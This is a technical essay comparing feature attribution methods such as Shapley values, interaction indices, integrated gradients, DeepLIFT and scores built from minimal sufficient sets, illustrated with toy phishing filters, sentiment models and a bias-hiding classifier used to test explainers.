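A sender can get past the first filter by deleting either feature, but has to delete both to get past the second. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for the two filters, so the sender can't use them to determine whether deleting one feature is enough. Leave-one-out scores differ between the filters, so when a feature has a substantial Shapley value and a leave-one-out score of zero, an analyst should suspect that another feature can replace it.

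The *interaction* in the last row is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none). It is the effect of adding both features minus the sum of the effects of adding each one alone. For "A and B" it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the output requires both features. For "A or B" it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because each feature makes the other redundant.

The two rules get equal scores, as we can see by writing each as a sum of products, with 1 for a feature we keep and 0 for one we remove. "A and B" is then AB, and "A or B" is A + B − AB. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it. In the first rule, each feature gets half of AB. In the second, each gets 1 for its own term and loses half of AB, which also leaves 1/2. The phishing rule is A + BC − ABC, so the link gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the demand gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Each feature's score is a total of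 positive and negative terms, which we can't recover from the total.

Watson and colleagues describe the Shapley value as a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of a random set. They also cite the objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there is no standard way to turn a Shapley value into a statement about what the model does. For example, someone who reads "1/2 each" as "half the reason" could take it to describe either filter's rule.

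### Interaction scores and what they cost

With more than two features, the interaction between a pair depends on which other features are present. An *interaction index* averages it over sets of the others. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every set equally, and the Shapley interaction index gives each size of set the same total weight. For the phishing filter, the two indices agree:

| Pair | Interaction without the third feature | Interaction with it | Index |
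|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |

In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), a negative index is interpreted as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity. By that interpretation, the demand and the password request work together, and the link can substitute for either. This is much closer to the filter's real rule than the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

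*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* also interprets the Shapley index as one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. If the demand is always present, the link and the password request are interchangeable, so the link scores 1/2. If the demand is always absent, the link scores 1, so the difference is −1/2, as in the table.

These averages can also hide redundancy. In the earlier example, a filter flags any message with at least 10 of 20 warning signs. The interaction between any two signs depends on how many of the other 18 are present. If exactly eight are present, flagging the message requires both signs, so the interaction is +1. If exactly nine are present, either sign is enough, so it is −1. Otherwise it is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives the two nonzero cases the same total weight, so they cancel and every pair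 scores zero.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses a rule of this kind to argue that the Shapley interaction index can mislead. The Banzhaf interaction index for the 20 signs is about −0.019, and the negative value correctly indicates redundancy. The Shapley–Taylor index, a variant whose scores are designed to add up to the output, is 2/(20 × 19), or about +0.005. From these three numbers alone, an analyst could conclude that the signs were independent, slightly redundant or slightly complementary.

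*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) describes the interaction measured in game theory as synergy minus redundancy, so a positive or negative value shows only which one dominates. A zero could mean that neither is present or that both are present in equal amounts. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares the main indices, which have different mathematical properties. The Shapley interaction index, for example, lacks the efficiency property that makes ordinary Shapley values add up to the output.

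The amount of computation depends on how many interactions the analyst wants. With 40 features there are 780 pairs, and each exact index averages over 2³⁸ sets of the other features. Regression takes less computation, because adding a product term for each pair to the linear surrogate lets us estimate all the pairs from one collection of random removals. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) restates the known result that the coefficient of such a term in the best fit is the Banzhaf interaction index. With 40 features the surrogate has 821 coefficients, so the analyst needs at least 821 runs of the model.

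Some routes involve more than two features, so pairs alone can't fully describe them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes *n-Shapley values*, which include interactions among groups of up to n features. If n equals the number of features, the result is the complete sum of products, such as A + BC − ABC. That sum contains all the information in v, but it can have as many terms as there are sets of features, which is over a trillion for 40 features. Researchers often set the larger interactions to zero to keep the problem manageable, but this is safe only if the model has few routes that need many features. I would first compute interactions among the highest-scoring features, then check any apparent redundancy by removing those features together.

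### "Nice", "good" and "very good"

Camburu and colleagues built a small sentiment model to show that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets can give different explanations even when we know exactly how a model works. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

The first review is "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The model returns 0.7, and the only minimal sufficient set is {"nice"}. Adding "nice" first raises the score by 0.7, and adding it after "good" raises the score by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" first raises the score by 0.6, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.3. "Good" therefore gets three-sevenths of the credit, even though deleting it doesn't change the output.

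The disagreement is greater for the second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The model returns 0.9.

| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient set? | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.417 | yes | 0.2 |
| "nice" | 0.367 | no | 0 |
| "very" | 0.117 | yes | 0.2 |

"Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although "very", unlike "nice", was necessary for the score of 0.9. This credit comes from versions of the review that lack "good" or "very", where adding "nice" usually raises the score by 0.7. "Very" has an effect only when "good" is present, and then it adds just 0.2 or 0.3.

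Camburu and colleagues argue that both explanations are correct because they answer different questions. In her thesis, Camburu calls a minimal sufficient set a *pointwise* explanation, since it identifies the features the model used on this input. She calls the Shapley value a *neighbourhood* explanation, since it averages a feature's importance over altered versions of the input. If "good" were removed from the second review, the model would use "nice" to return 0.7, and "very" would not contribute. Someone who cares how the model behaves when words are missing therefore has a reason to rank "nice" above "very".

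I find this a persuasive defence of the Shapley value, but it also limits how we should describe one. We can tell the reviewer that "nice" has a large average effect when we remove words at random, but not that it produced a large part of the 0.9, because the model returns 0.9 for "very good" with or without "nice". The two explanations often agree when an input has only one route, which may be why researchers have compared the methods as if they measured the same thing.

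Camburu and colleagues suggest using both the sufficient set and the Shapley values. For the first review, the sufficient set shows that "nice" was enough, and the Shapley value shows that the model also responds to "good". We can infer from the two together that "good" was redundant in this review but still relevant to the model. Camburu and colleagues leave the choice between the explanations to users, who need to know which one they are getting.

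### Asking people to share the credit

Lundberg and Lee tried to settle which scores are best by asking people. They recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest number of questions any of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so together they earned $5. Participants most often divided the credit as $3, $2 and $0.

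The first man's Shapley value is 3, the average of the 5 he adds to the maximum if we include him before the second man and the 1 he adds if we include him after. The second man's is 2, because he adds 4 if he comes first and 0 if he comes second. In a separate task about symptoms, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers in the two tasks agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the values from other methods, and took this as support for using SHAP.

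Camburu and colleagues object that this treats the Shapley explanation as the only correct one for the maximum. They also say that Lundberg and Lee claimed everyone gave the same answer and did not report the number of participants or their instructions. This second criticism is partly mistaken. The caption to the results gives 52 participants for the story about the men and 30 for the symptoms, and it describes the answers shown only as the most common. But the paper summarizes the instructions without quoting them, and the caption doesn't give the number of people who chose the most common answers, which could have been nearly all of the participants or a minority.

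The wording of the task matters more than the number of participants. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit for money that three men had earned, which invites them to think about fairness, the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve. Only the first man contributed under the definition of a minimal sufficient set, because his 5 correct answers were enough to earn the $5, and the second man's 4 were not. If the researchers had asked whose score determined the payment, participants might well have named only the first man. Camburu calls for larger and better documented studies, which would need to vary the question as well as the method of explanation.

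## Scores from gradients

Averaging over combinations of features takes many runs of the model. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them in just one order takes 10,000 runs. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, needs only one backward pass through the network to give the *gradient* of the output, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature increases slightly. Multiplying a feature's rate by its value gives a score known as *gradient × input*. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, that score is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

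### Two features that saturate the output

The model F = min(1, 2a + b) has two features, a and b, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. Both are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, which represents their removal. Either feature alone gives an output of 1, because min(1, 2) and min(1, 1) both equal 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b}, and the Shapley values are both 1/2, as they were for "A or B".

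At the input, 2a + b is 3, which is above the cap of 1. A small change to either feature leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. Such an output is called *saturated*. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar network with two inputs and a capped sum to show that gradients and single removals both fail in this case.

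Gradient × input fails too, because the product is zero whenever the gradient is zero. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that it mitigates saturation, but it doesn't in F or, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, in their network. It does little better when the gradient is small but nonzero. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), raising a feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but gradient × input gives the feature only about 0.034.

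A model's output can saturate even without redundant features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would bring the output down to 0. A leave-one-out score of zero shows that the output stays the same when the feature is removed, but a zero gradient doesn't show this.

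### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For F, both features equal t along this line, so 2a + b equals 3t and reaches the cap at t = 1/3. Until then, the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. Afterwards both are 0. The scores are therefore 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for a and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for b.

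The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*, and it is the same as the efficiency of Shapley values. The gradient doesn't exist at t = 1/3, where the slope changes abruptly, but a single point doesn't affect the integral. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) allows for such points by requiring a gradient only at almost every point of the path.

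Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. With 20 evenly spaced steps ending at the input, six fall before t = 1/3, so the scores for F are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. With 100 steps they are 0.66 and 0.33. With one step, the method becomes gradient × input, and both scores are 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far from the right value.

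*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth enough models, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and a few other common properties gives each feature a score of gradient × input plus a remainder. F has a sharp corner between the baseline and the input, and its scores consist entirely of the remainder.

### Models that agree on every combination

Integrated gradients gives feature a twice as much credit as feature b, although either was enough alone. This happens because of how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. All four models in the table output 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when either or both are 1.

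| Model | Score of a | Score of b | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2a + b) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, a + 2b) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, 99a + b) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Integrated gradients divides the credit according to how fast each feature raises the sum towards the cap. We can bring b's score as close to zero as we like by making a's coefficient larger, even though b alone would still produce the full output. A feature with a low integrated gradients score may therefore still be sufficient alone.

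*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the difference between the Shapley value and integrated gradients geometrically. With two features, the four present-or-absent combinations are the corners of a square. The Shapley value averages over routes along the edges, switching one feature fully on at a time, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. We can get from the Shapley value to integrated gradients by cutting each feature into many small increments and calculating Shapley values for those. A random order then raises both features at about the same rate, so the route approaches the diagonal.

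Whether the diagonal is a better guide depends on whether the inputs along it are meaningful. For an image with a black baseline, these inputs are dimmer copies of the image, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require. For text, a network turns each word into a list of numbers, and scaling those numbers down usually gives a list that doesn't correspond to any word. The credit can then depend on the network's outputs for inputs that no user could send.

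### The phishing filter as a smooth function

The phishing filter needs a version with intermediate values before we can calculate its gradients. The sum of products from the previous section provides one: a + bc − abc, where a, b and c stand for the link, the demand and the password request. Along the diagonal, all three equal t. The link's gradient is 1 − bc, or 1 − t², and the demand's is c − ac, or t − t². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives:

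- Link: 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- Demand: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
- Password request: 1/6, by symmetry with the demand

These are the Shapley values because the function is *multilinear*, meaning that no variable appears more than once in any term. In a product of k variables, each variable's gradient along the diagonal is tᵏ⁻¹, which integrates to 1/k. Integrated gradients therefore divides each term equally among its variables, as the Shapley value does, and both methods sum the results over the terms.

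Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every choice of baseline and input exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and a separate function of each variable. They trace the link between multilinear functions and the Shapley value to Owen's 1972 work.

A trained network might instead compute the filter as min(1, ReLU(2a + b + c − 1)), which gives the same flags for every combination of features. Along the diagonal, 2a + b + c − 1 is 4t − 1, so the output starts to rise at t = 1/4 and reaches 1 at t = 1/2. Integrated gradients now gives the link 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 and the other two features 1/4 each. The link's credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although both versions treat every real message identically.

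The plain gradient at the full message is zero for every feature in both versions. In the multilinear version, it equals the leave-one-out score because the output is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed.

### The larger and the smaller of two numbers

The two methods' scores differ more when the output is a maximum. Let the output be the larger of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the values are t and 3t, so x₂ is larger everywhere past the baseline and x₁'s gradient there is 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3. The Shapley values are (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for x₁ and (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for x₂.

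In the story of the three men with 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, integrated gradients would give the first man all $5. This matches the minimal sufficient set, but not the split of $3, $2 and $0 that participants chose most often.

The method is least stable when the two inputs are nearly equal. If x₁ is 2.99 and x₂ is 3, x₂ gets all the credit. If x₁ rises to 3.01, all the credit moves to x₁. If both are exactly 3, the function has a corner, and therefore no gradient, all along the diagonal, so the scores depend on how the software handles ties. The Shapley values for this tie are 1.5 each.

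Sundararajan and colleagues also consider the minimum of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, again with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, which they call the critical variable, and the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Sundararajan and Najmi also decline to choose between the methods for the minimum of 5 and 1. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both numbers are present.

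Choosing a score is easier for a particular question. Reducing x₂ slightly from 3 doesn't change the minimum, which supports giving x₂ a score of zero. But removing x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so that zero would mislead someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the output.

The axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi use to distinguish the methods can also help in choosing between them. Shapley values satisfy *demand monotonicity*, which means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. Integrated gradients can violate this. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ fixed at 1, it gives x₁ a score of 0.5 when x₁ is 0.5, but a score of 0 when x₁ is 3. Integrated gradients instead satisfies *proportionality*, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the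 features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, compared the two methods on ReLU networks fitted to data simulated from two formulas, one of which included a maximum. For 100 random inputs, they judged the differences "not excessively big" and recommended Shapley values because they also work for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. They did not select inputs with redundant evidence, so their result is only weak evidence that the methods agree on overdetermined outputs.

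### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues first described DeepLIFT in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). They designed it to give credit even where the gradient is zero, since a zero gradient can be misleading. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, the baseline, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. Its *Rescale* rule then replaces the slope at each neuron with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with slopes.

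For F, DeepLIFT divides the rise in the output, from 0 to 1, by the rise in the sum 2a + b, from 0 to 3, which gives a ratio of 1/3. Since a adds 2 to the sum and b adds 1, their scores are 2/3 and 1/3. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because F depends on a single weighted sum, and the average slope along the path is the total rise in the output divided by the total rise in that sum. DeepLIFT computes these scores in one backward pass.

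The Rescale rule also gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller number. Unlike Sundararajan and colleagues, Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum. They added a second rule, *RevealCancel*, which separates the influences that raise a neuron's input from those that lower it and gives each group its Shapley value. Under this rule, each number gets half the output of the minimum. For F, the scores are still 2/3 and 1/3, because a and b influence the neuron's input in the same direction, so there is nothing to separate.

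For the maximum of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, RevealCancel gives the Shapley values, 0.5 and 2.5, if the network calculates the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Inside the ReLU, x₂ contributes 3 and x₁ contributes −1. The 3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so x₂ scores the average, 2.5. The −1 changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, an average of −0.5. Since x₁ also adds 1 outside the ReLU, its total score is 0.5. Rescale gives 0 and 3 for the same network. If the network uses a built-in maximum operation instead, Shrikumar and colleagues offer no better rule than the gradient, which also gives 0 and 3.

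DeepLIFT's scores can therefore depend on how engineers build a network as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that have the same output for every possible input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of 0, the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, which doesn't justify giving x₁ more credit in the second.

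Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the rules on simulated DNA, inserting up to three copies of each of two short patterns into sequences of 200 letters. One task was to recognize sequences that contained both patterns. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear copy of one pattern a score of zero or less, even though the task required it. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. When a sequence had several copies of a pattern, RevealCancel spread the credit among them. Repetition can therefore dilute these scores, as it does Shapley values.

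### What a zero means

A null feature such as the greeting should score zero, a rule that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls the "dummy" axiom. But a feature that scores zero may still affect the output. Gradient × input gives zero to all five features in the table, although the model uses all but the first.

| Feature | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
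|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greeting in the phishing filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b in min(1, 2a + b) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x = 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 1 in max(1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The 3 in min(1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

*Null importance* (2026) attributes such disagreements to the methods' different "nulls", meaning what each one counts as unimportant. A zero gradient shows only that a tiny change to the feature, with everything else fixed, wouldn't affect the output. A zero from integrated gradients shows that the feature had no net effect along one line from one baseline. Positive and negative effects may have cancelled along that line, or the output may have depended on the feature only away from it.

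The choice of baseline alone can also produce zero scores. If the baseline for F had b = 1 instead of 0, the output would already be 1, and both features would score 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns more generally that integrated gradients can give zero when the path crosses only flat regions, even if the feature affects the output nearby. If every score is zero, an analyst should first check whether the outputs at the baseline and the input are the same, in which case there is no difference to divide among the features.

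If the outputs differ, the next test is to remove the zero-scoring feature completely. In the minimum, this shows that the 3 was necessary. If the output doesn't change, the analyst should remove the feature together with the highest-scoring ones. In the maximum, removing the 3 lowers the output to 1, and removing both numbers lowers it to 0, so the 1 would have supported part of the output without the 3. Before concluding that the model ignores a feature, the analyst also has to vary it from other starting inputs, as with the columns of a table.

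## Scores computed from the list of sufficient sets

A complete list of the minimal sufficient sets shows which features contributed, so an analyst doesn't need to test a score of zero any further. Several researchers compute scores from this list so that exactly the contributing features score above zero. They disagree about how much credit to give each set and how to divide that credit among the set's features.

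### Counting sets and dividing credit

The simplest score is the share of sufficient sets that contain the feature. The phishing message has two sets, {A} and {B, C}. The link (A), the demand (B) and the password request (C) each appear in one set, so each scores 1/2, and the greeting (D) scores 0. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) calls this share *formal feature attribution*. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) counts the sets that contain the feature without dividing by the total, so A, B and C each score 1. It calls this count the *Holler–Packel index*, after a measure of voting power.

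The share also identifies necessary features, because it equals 1 exactly when every set contains the feature. Yu and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One prediction had two minimal sufficient sets, one containing education and working hours and the other containing education and marital status. Education has a share of 1, while working hours and marital status each have a share of 1/2. Neither LIME nor SHAP ranked education highest, and both gave some credit to the person's family relationship, which is in neither set.

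The *Deegan–Packel index* gives every set the same credit and divides it equally among the set's features. If the two sets in the phishing message get 1/2 each, the link scores 1/2, and the demand and the password request score 1/4 each. Biradar and colleagues give each set a credit of 1, which doubles these scores. Yu and colleagues offer the version whose scores add up to 1 as an alternative to the plain share, because appearing in many sets of two features arguably matters more than appearing in the same number of sets of ten.

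Biradar and colleagues add a third score, the *responsibility index*. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the feature, or 0 if there is no such set. The link scores 1, and the demand and the password request each score 1/2. They name it after Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but that measure gives all three features 1/2 because it depends on the smallest contrastive set.

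| Feature | Share of sets | Deegan–Packel, adding up to 1 | Responsibility index | Chockler and Halpern's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link in the phishing message | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The demand in the phishing message | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either feature in "A and B" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either feature in "A or B" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any of 20 warning signs when 10 are enough | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/10 | 1/11 |

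The two kinds of responsibility rank "A and B" and "A or B" in opposite orders. A responsibility index of 1 means the feature was enough alone, while a degree of 1 means changing the feature alone would change the output. In the election won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1 but an index of only 1/6, because it takes all six to guarantee the result. In the 11–0 election, both numbers are 1/6. The earlier *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) also defines a "responsibility index", but it applies the formula to contrastive sets, so its index does match Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which kind of set a paper uses.

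Unlike Shapley values, the share of sets distinguishes "A and B" from "A or B". The version of Deegan–Packel that adds up to 1 also fails to distinguish them, because both it and the Shapley value divide a fixed total equally between two interchangeable features.

### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues show that each of their three indices is the only index with a certain list of properties. All three share two properties, *symmetry* (renumbering the features doesn't change their scores) and *null feature* (a feature in no minimal sufficient set scores 0).

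The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices also share *minimal monotonicity*. If every sufficient set containing a feature in one case is also on the list in another, the feature's score in the second case must be at least as high. If the sets containing it are the same in both cases, its scores must be equal. The two indices differ only in the required total. Holler–Packel scores must add up to the combined size of all the sets, which is 3 for the phishing message, while Deegan–Packel scores must add up to the number of sets, which is 2.

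These results don't much help an analyst choose between the two indices, since someone with no view on the indices would probably have no view on the totals. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the Holler–Packel total is "not intuitively obvious" and serves mainly to limit how large the scores can get.

The responsibility index must satisfy different properties. A feature's score must depend on the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, and a smaller set must give a higher score. A feature must score 1 if its only sufficient set contains nothing else. If several contributing features are merged into one, the merged feature must not score more than the sum of their scores, and it must score exactly that sum when the group is the smallest sufficient set for each of its members. For example, merging the demand and the password request gives a feature that scores 1, which equals 1/2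 + 1/2.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no scoring method can satisfy symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity and always give scores that add up to 1. To see why, suppose {A} is the only sufficient set, so A must score 1. If the model changes so that B alone is also sufficient, the sets that contain A stay the same, so A must still score 1. By the same argument, B must score 1, and the total is 2.

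An analyst therefore has to choose between scores that are shares of a whole and scores that stay the same when another sufficient set is added. Formal feature attribution divides by the number of sets, so A's score falls from 1 to 1/2 here, and each of ten interchangeable features would score 1/10. All three indices, as Biradar and colleagues define them, would give each of the ten a score of 1.

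### A classifier built to hide its bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers designed to fool LIME and SHAP, using an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. Each classifier first checks whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the classifier uses only a sensitive feature such as race to make its decision. Otherwise, it uses harmless features. LIME and SHAP test the classifier largely on unrealistic inputs, which they create by removing features, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless rule.

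The Compas dataset has records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. The German Credit dataset has records of 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature. For each test case, the researchers listed all the minimal sufficient sets, computed the indices and recorded which features ranked first. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first. The Compas results are for attacks with two harmless features.

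| Attack and dataset | Method under attack | Responsibility index | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Compas | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| SHAP, Compas | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

The responsibility index seems to do best, but features could tie for first place. In the LIME attack on Compas, it also ranked each of the two harmless features first in 60.1% of cases, compared with 15.7% for the other two indices. It therefore often tied race with a feature that had little to do with the decision. An auditor would learn more about which feature matters most from Holler–Packel or Deegan–Packel here.

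The indices were also computed with more access to the classifier than LIME and SHAP need, since those methods only have to run a model. The search for sufficient sets used the classifier's structure to check every possible input. The experiment shows that an auditor with a complete list is hard to fool, but not that an auditor without access to the model's internals could obtain one.

### SHAP scores for features in no sufficient set

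Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can be misleading even without an attack. As SHAP defines them, they can give credit to a feature that is in no minimal sufficient set and give none to a feature that is in one. The earlier result that a feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when it contributes holds only if adding a feature never cancels the output. SHAP's definition doesn't guarantee this, because v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary, and keeping another feature at its value can lower this average.

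Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a classifier with three features. Feature 1 and feature 2 can each be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is class 1. When feature 1 is 0, one of the six combinations of the other features gives class 4, one gives class 7 and the other four give class 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), which the model puts in class 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees that class, so {1} is the only minimal sufficient set. With all inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

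| Features kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| 2 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, with or without others | 1 |

Adding feature 1 changes the average by −5/12 from the first row, −2/3 from the second, and 1/2 from each of the next two. The Shapley weights for these changes are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so feature 1 scores −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0. Feature 2 scores 1/12 and feature 3 scores −1/2, even though feature 1 is the only feature that matters under the definition of a sufficient set.

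This example is weak because it averages class labels as if they were amounts. Renaming class 7 as class 2 would change the scores without changing how the classifier sorts its inputs. An earlier example, from Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), avoids this problem. Its four features and its output are each either 0 or 1. When all four features are 0, the only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}, yet feature 1 gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. Feature 1 does affect the output for other inputs. For example, if feature 4 were 1, changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 would change the output from 1 to 0.

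Something similar happens with the phishing filter if we treat a missing link as a feature with the value 0. The filter flags a message with a demand and a password request but no link, and the only minimal sufficient set is {B, C}. If each feature is present in half of all messages, independently of the others, the SHAP scores are 7/24 for the demand, 7/24 for the password request and −5/24 for the missing link. The missing link played no part in the flag, but its negative score correctly reflects that messages without a link are less likely to be flagged.

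The disagreement is therefore partly about which question to answer, as it was with "nice" and "very good". The −5/24 is useful for finding how each value moves the average prediction, but not for finding what was enough for this flag. Someone who uses it for the latter may wrongly infer that the filter weighed the missing link against the other two features.

It is also unclear how often SHAP misleads in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures occur for true-or-false functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common these functions are. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) discourages using these scores because of this uncertainty, since a user can't tell which ones to trust.

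Yu and colleagues compared feature rankings by LIME and SHAP with those from exact formal feature attribution on 11 tabular datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, so both methods disagreed substantially with formal feature attribution. As Yu and colleagues state in their conclusion, these disagreements are errors by LIME and SHAP only if formal feature attribution is the right standard.

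### Keeping the formula and changing the function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes these failures entirely to the function v that researchers put into the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes replacing v with a function based on sufficiency, where v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Létoffé and colleagues call the results *corrected SHAP scores*.

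In the classifier with three features, the corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two. In the message without a link, the demand and the password request score 1/2 each and the missing link scores 0. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the earlier result applies, and all the contributing features and no others score above zero. An analyst can also compute these scores from the list of minimal sufficient sets, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one of them.

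The correction doesn't change the scores for the original phishing message, which are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the sufficient sets already had the value 1 in the table of v and all other sets had 0. The other drawbacks of the Shapley value also remain. The corrected scores are still the same for "A and B" as for "A or B", and they still fall when evidence is repeated.

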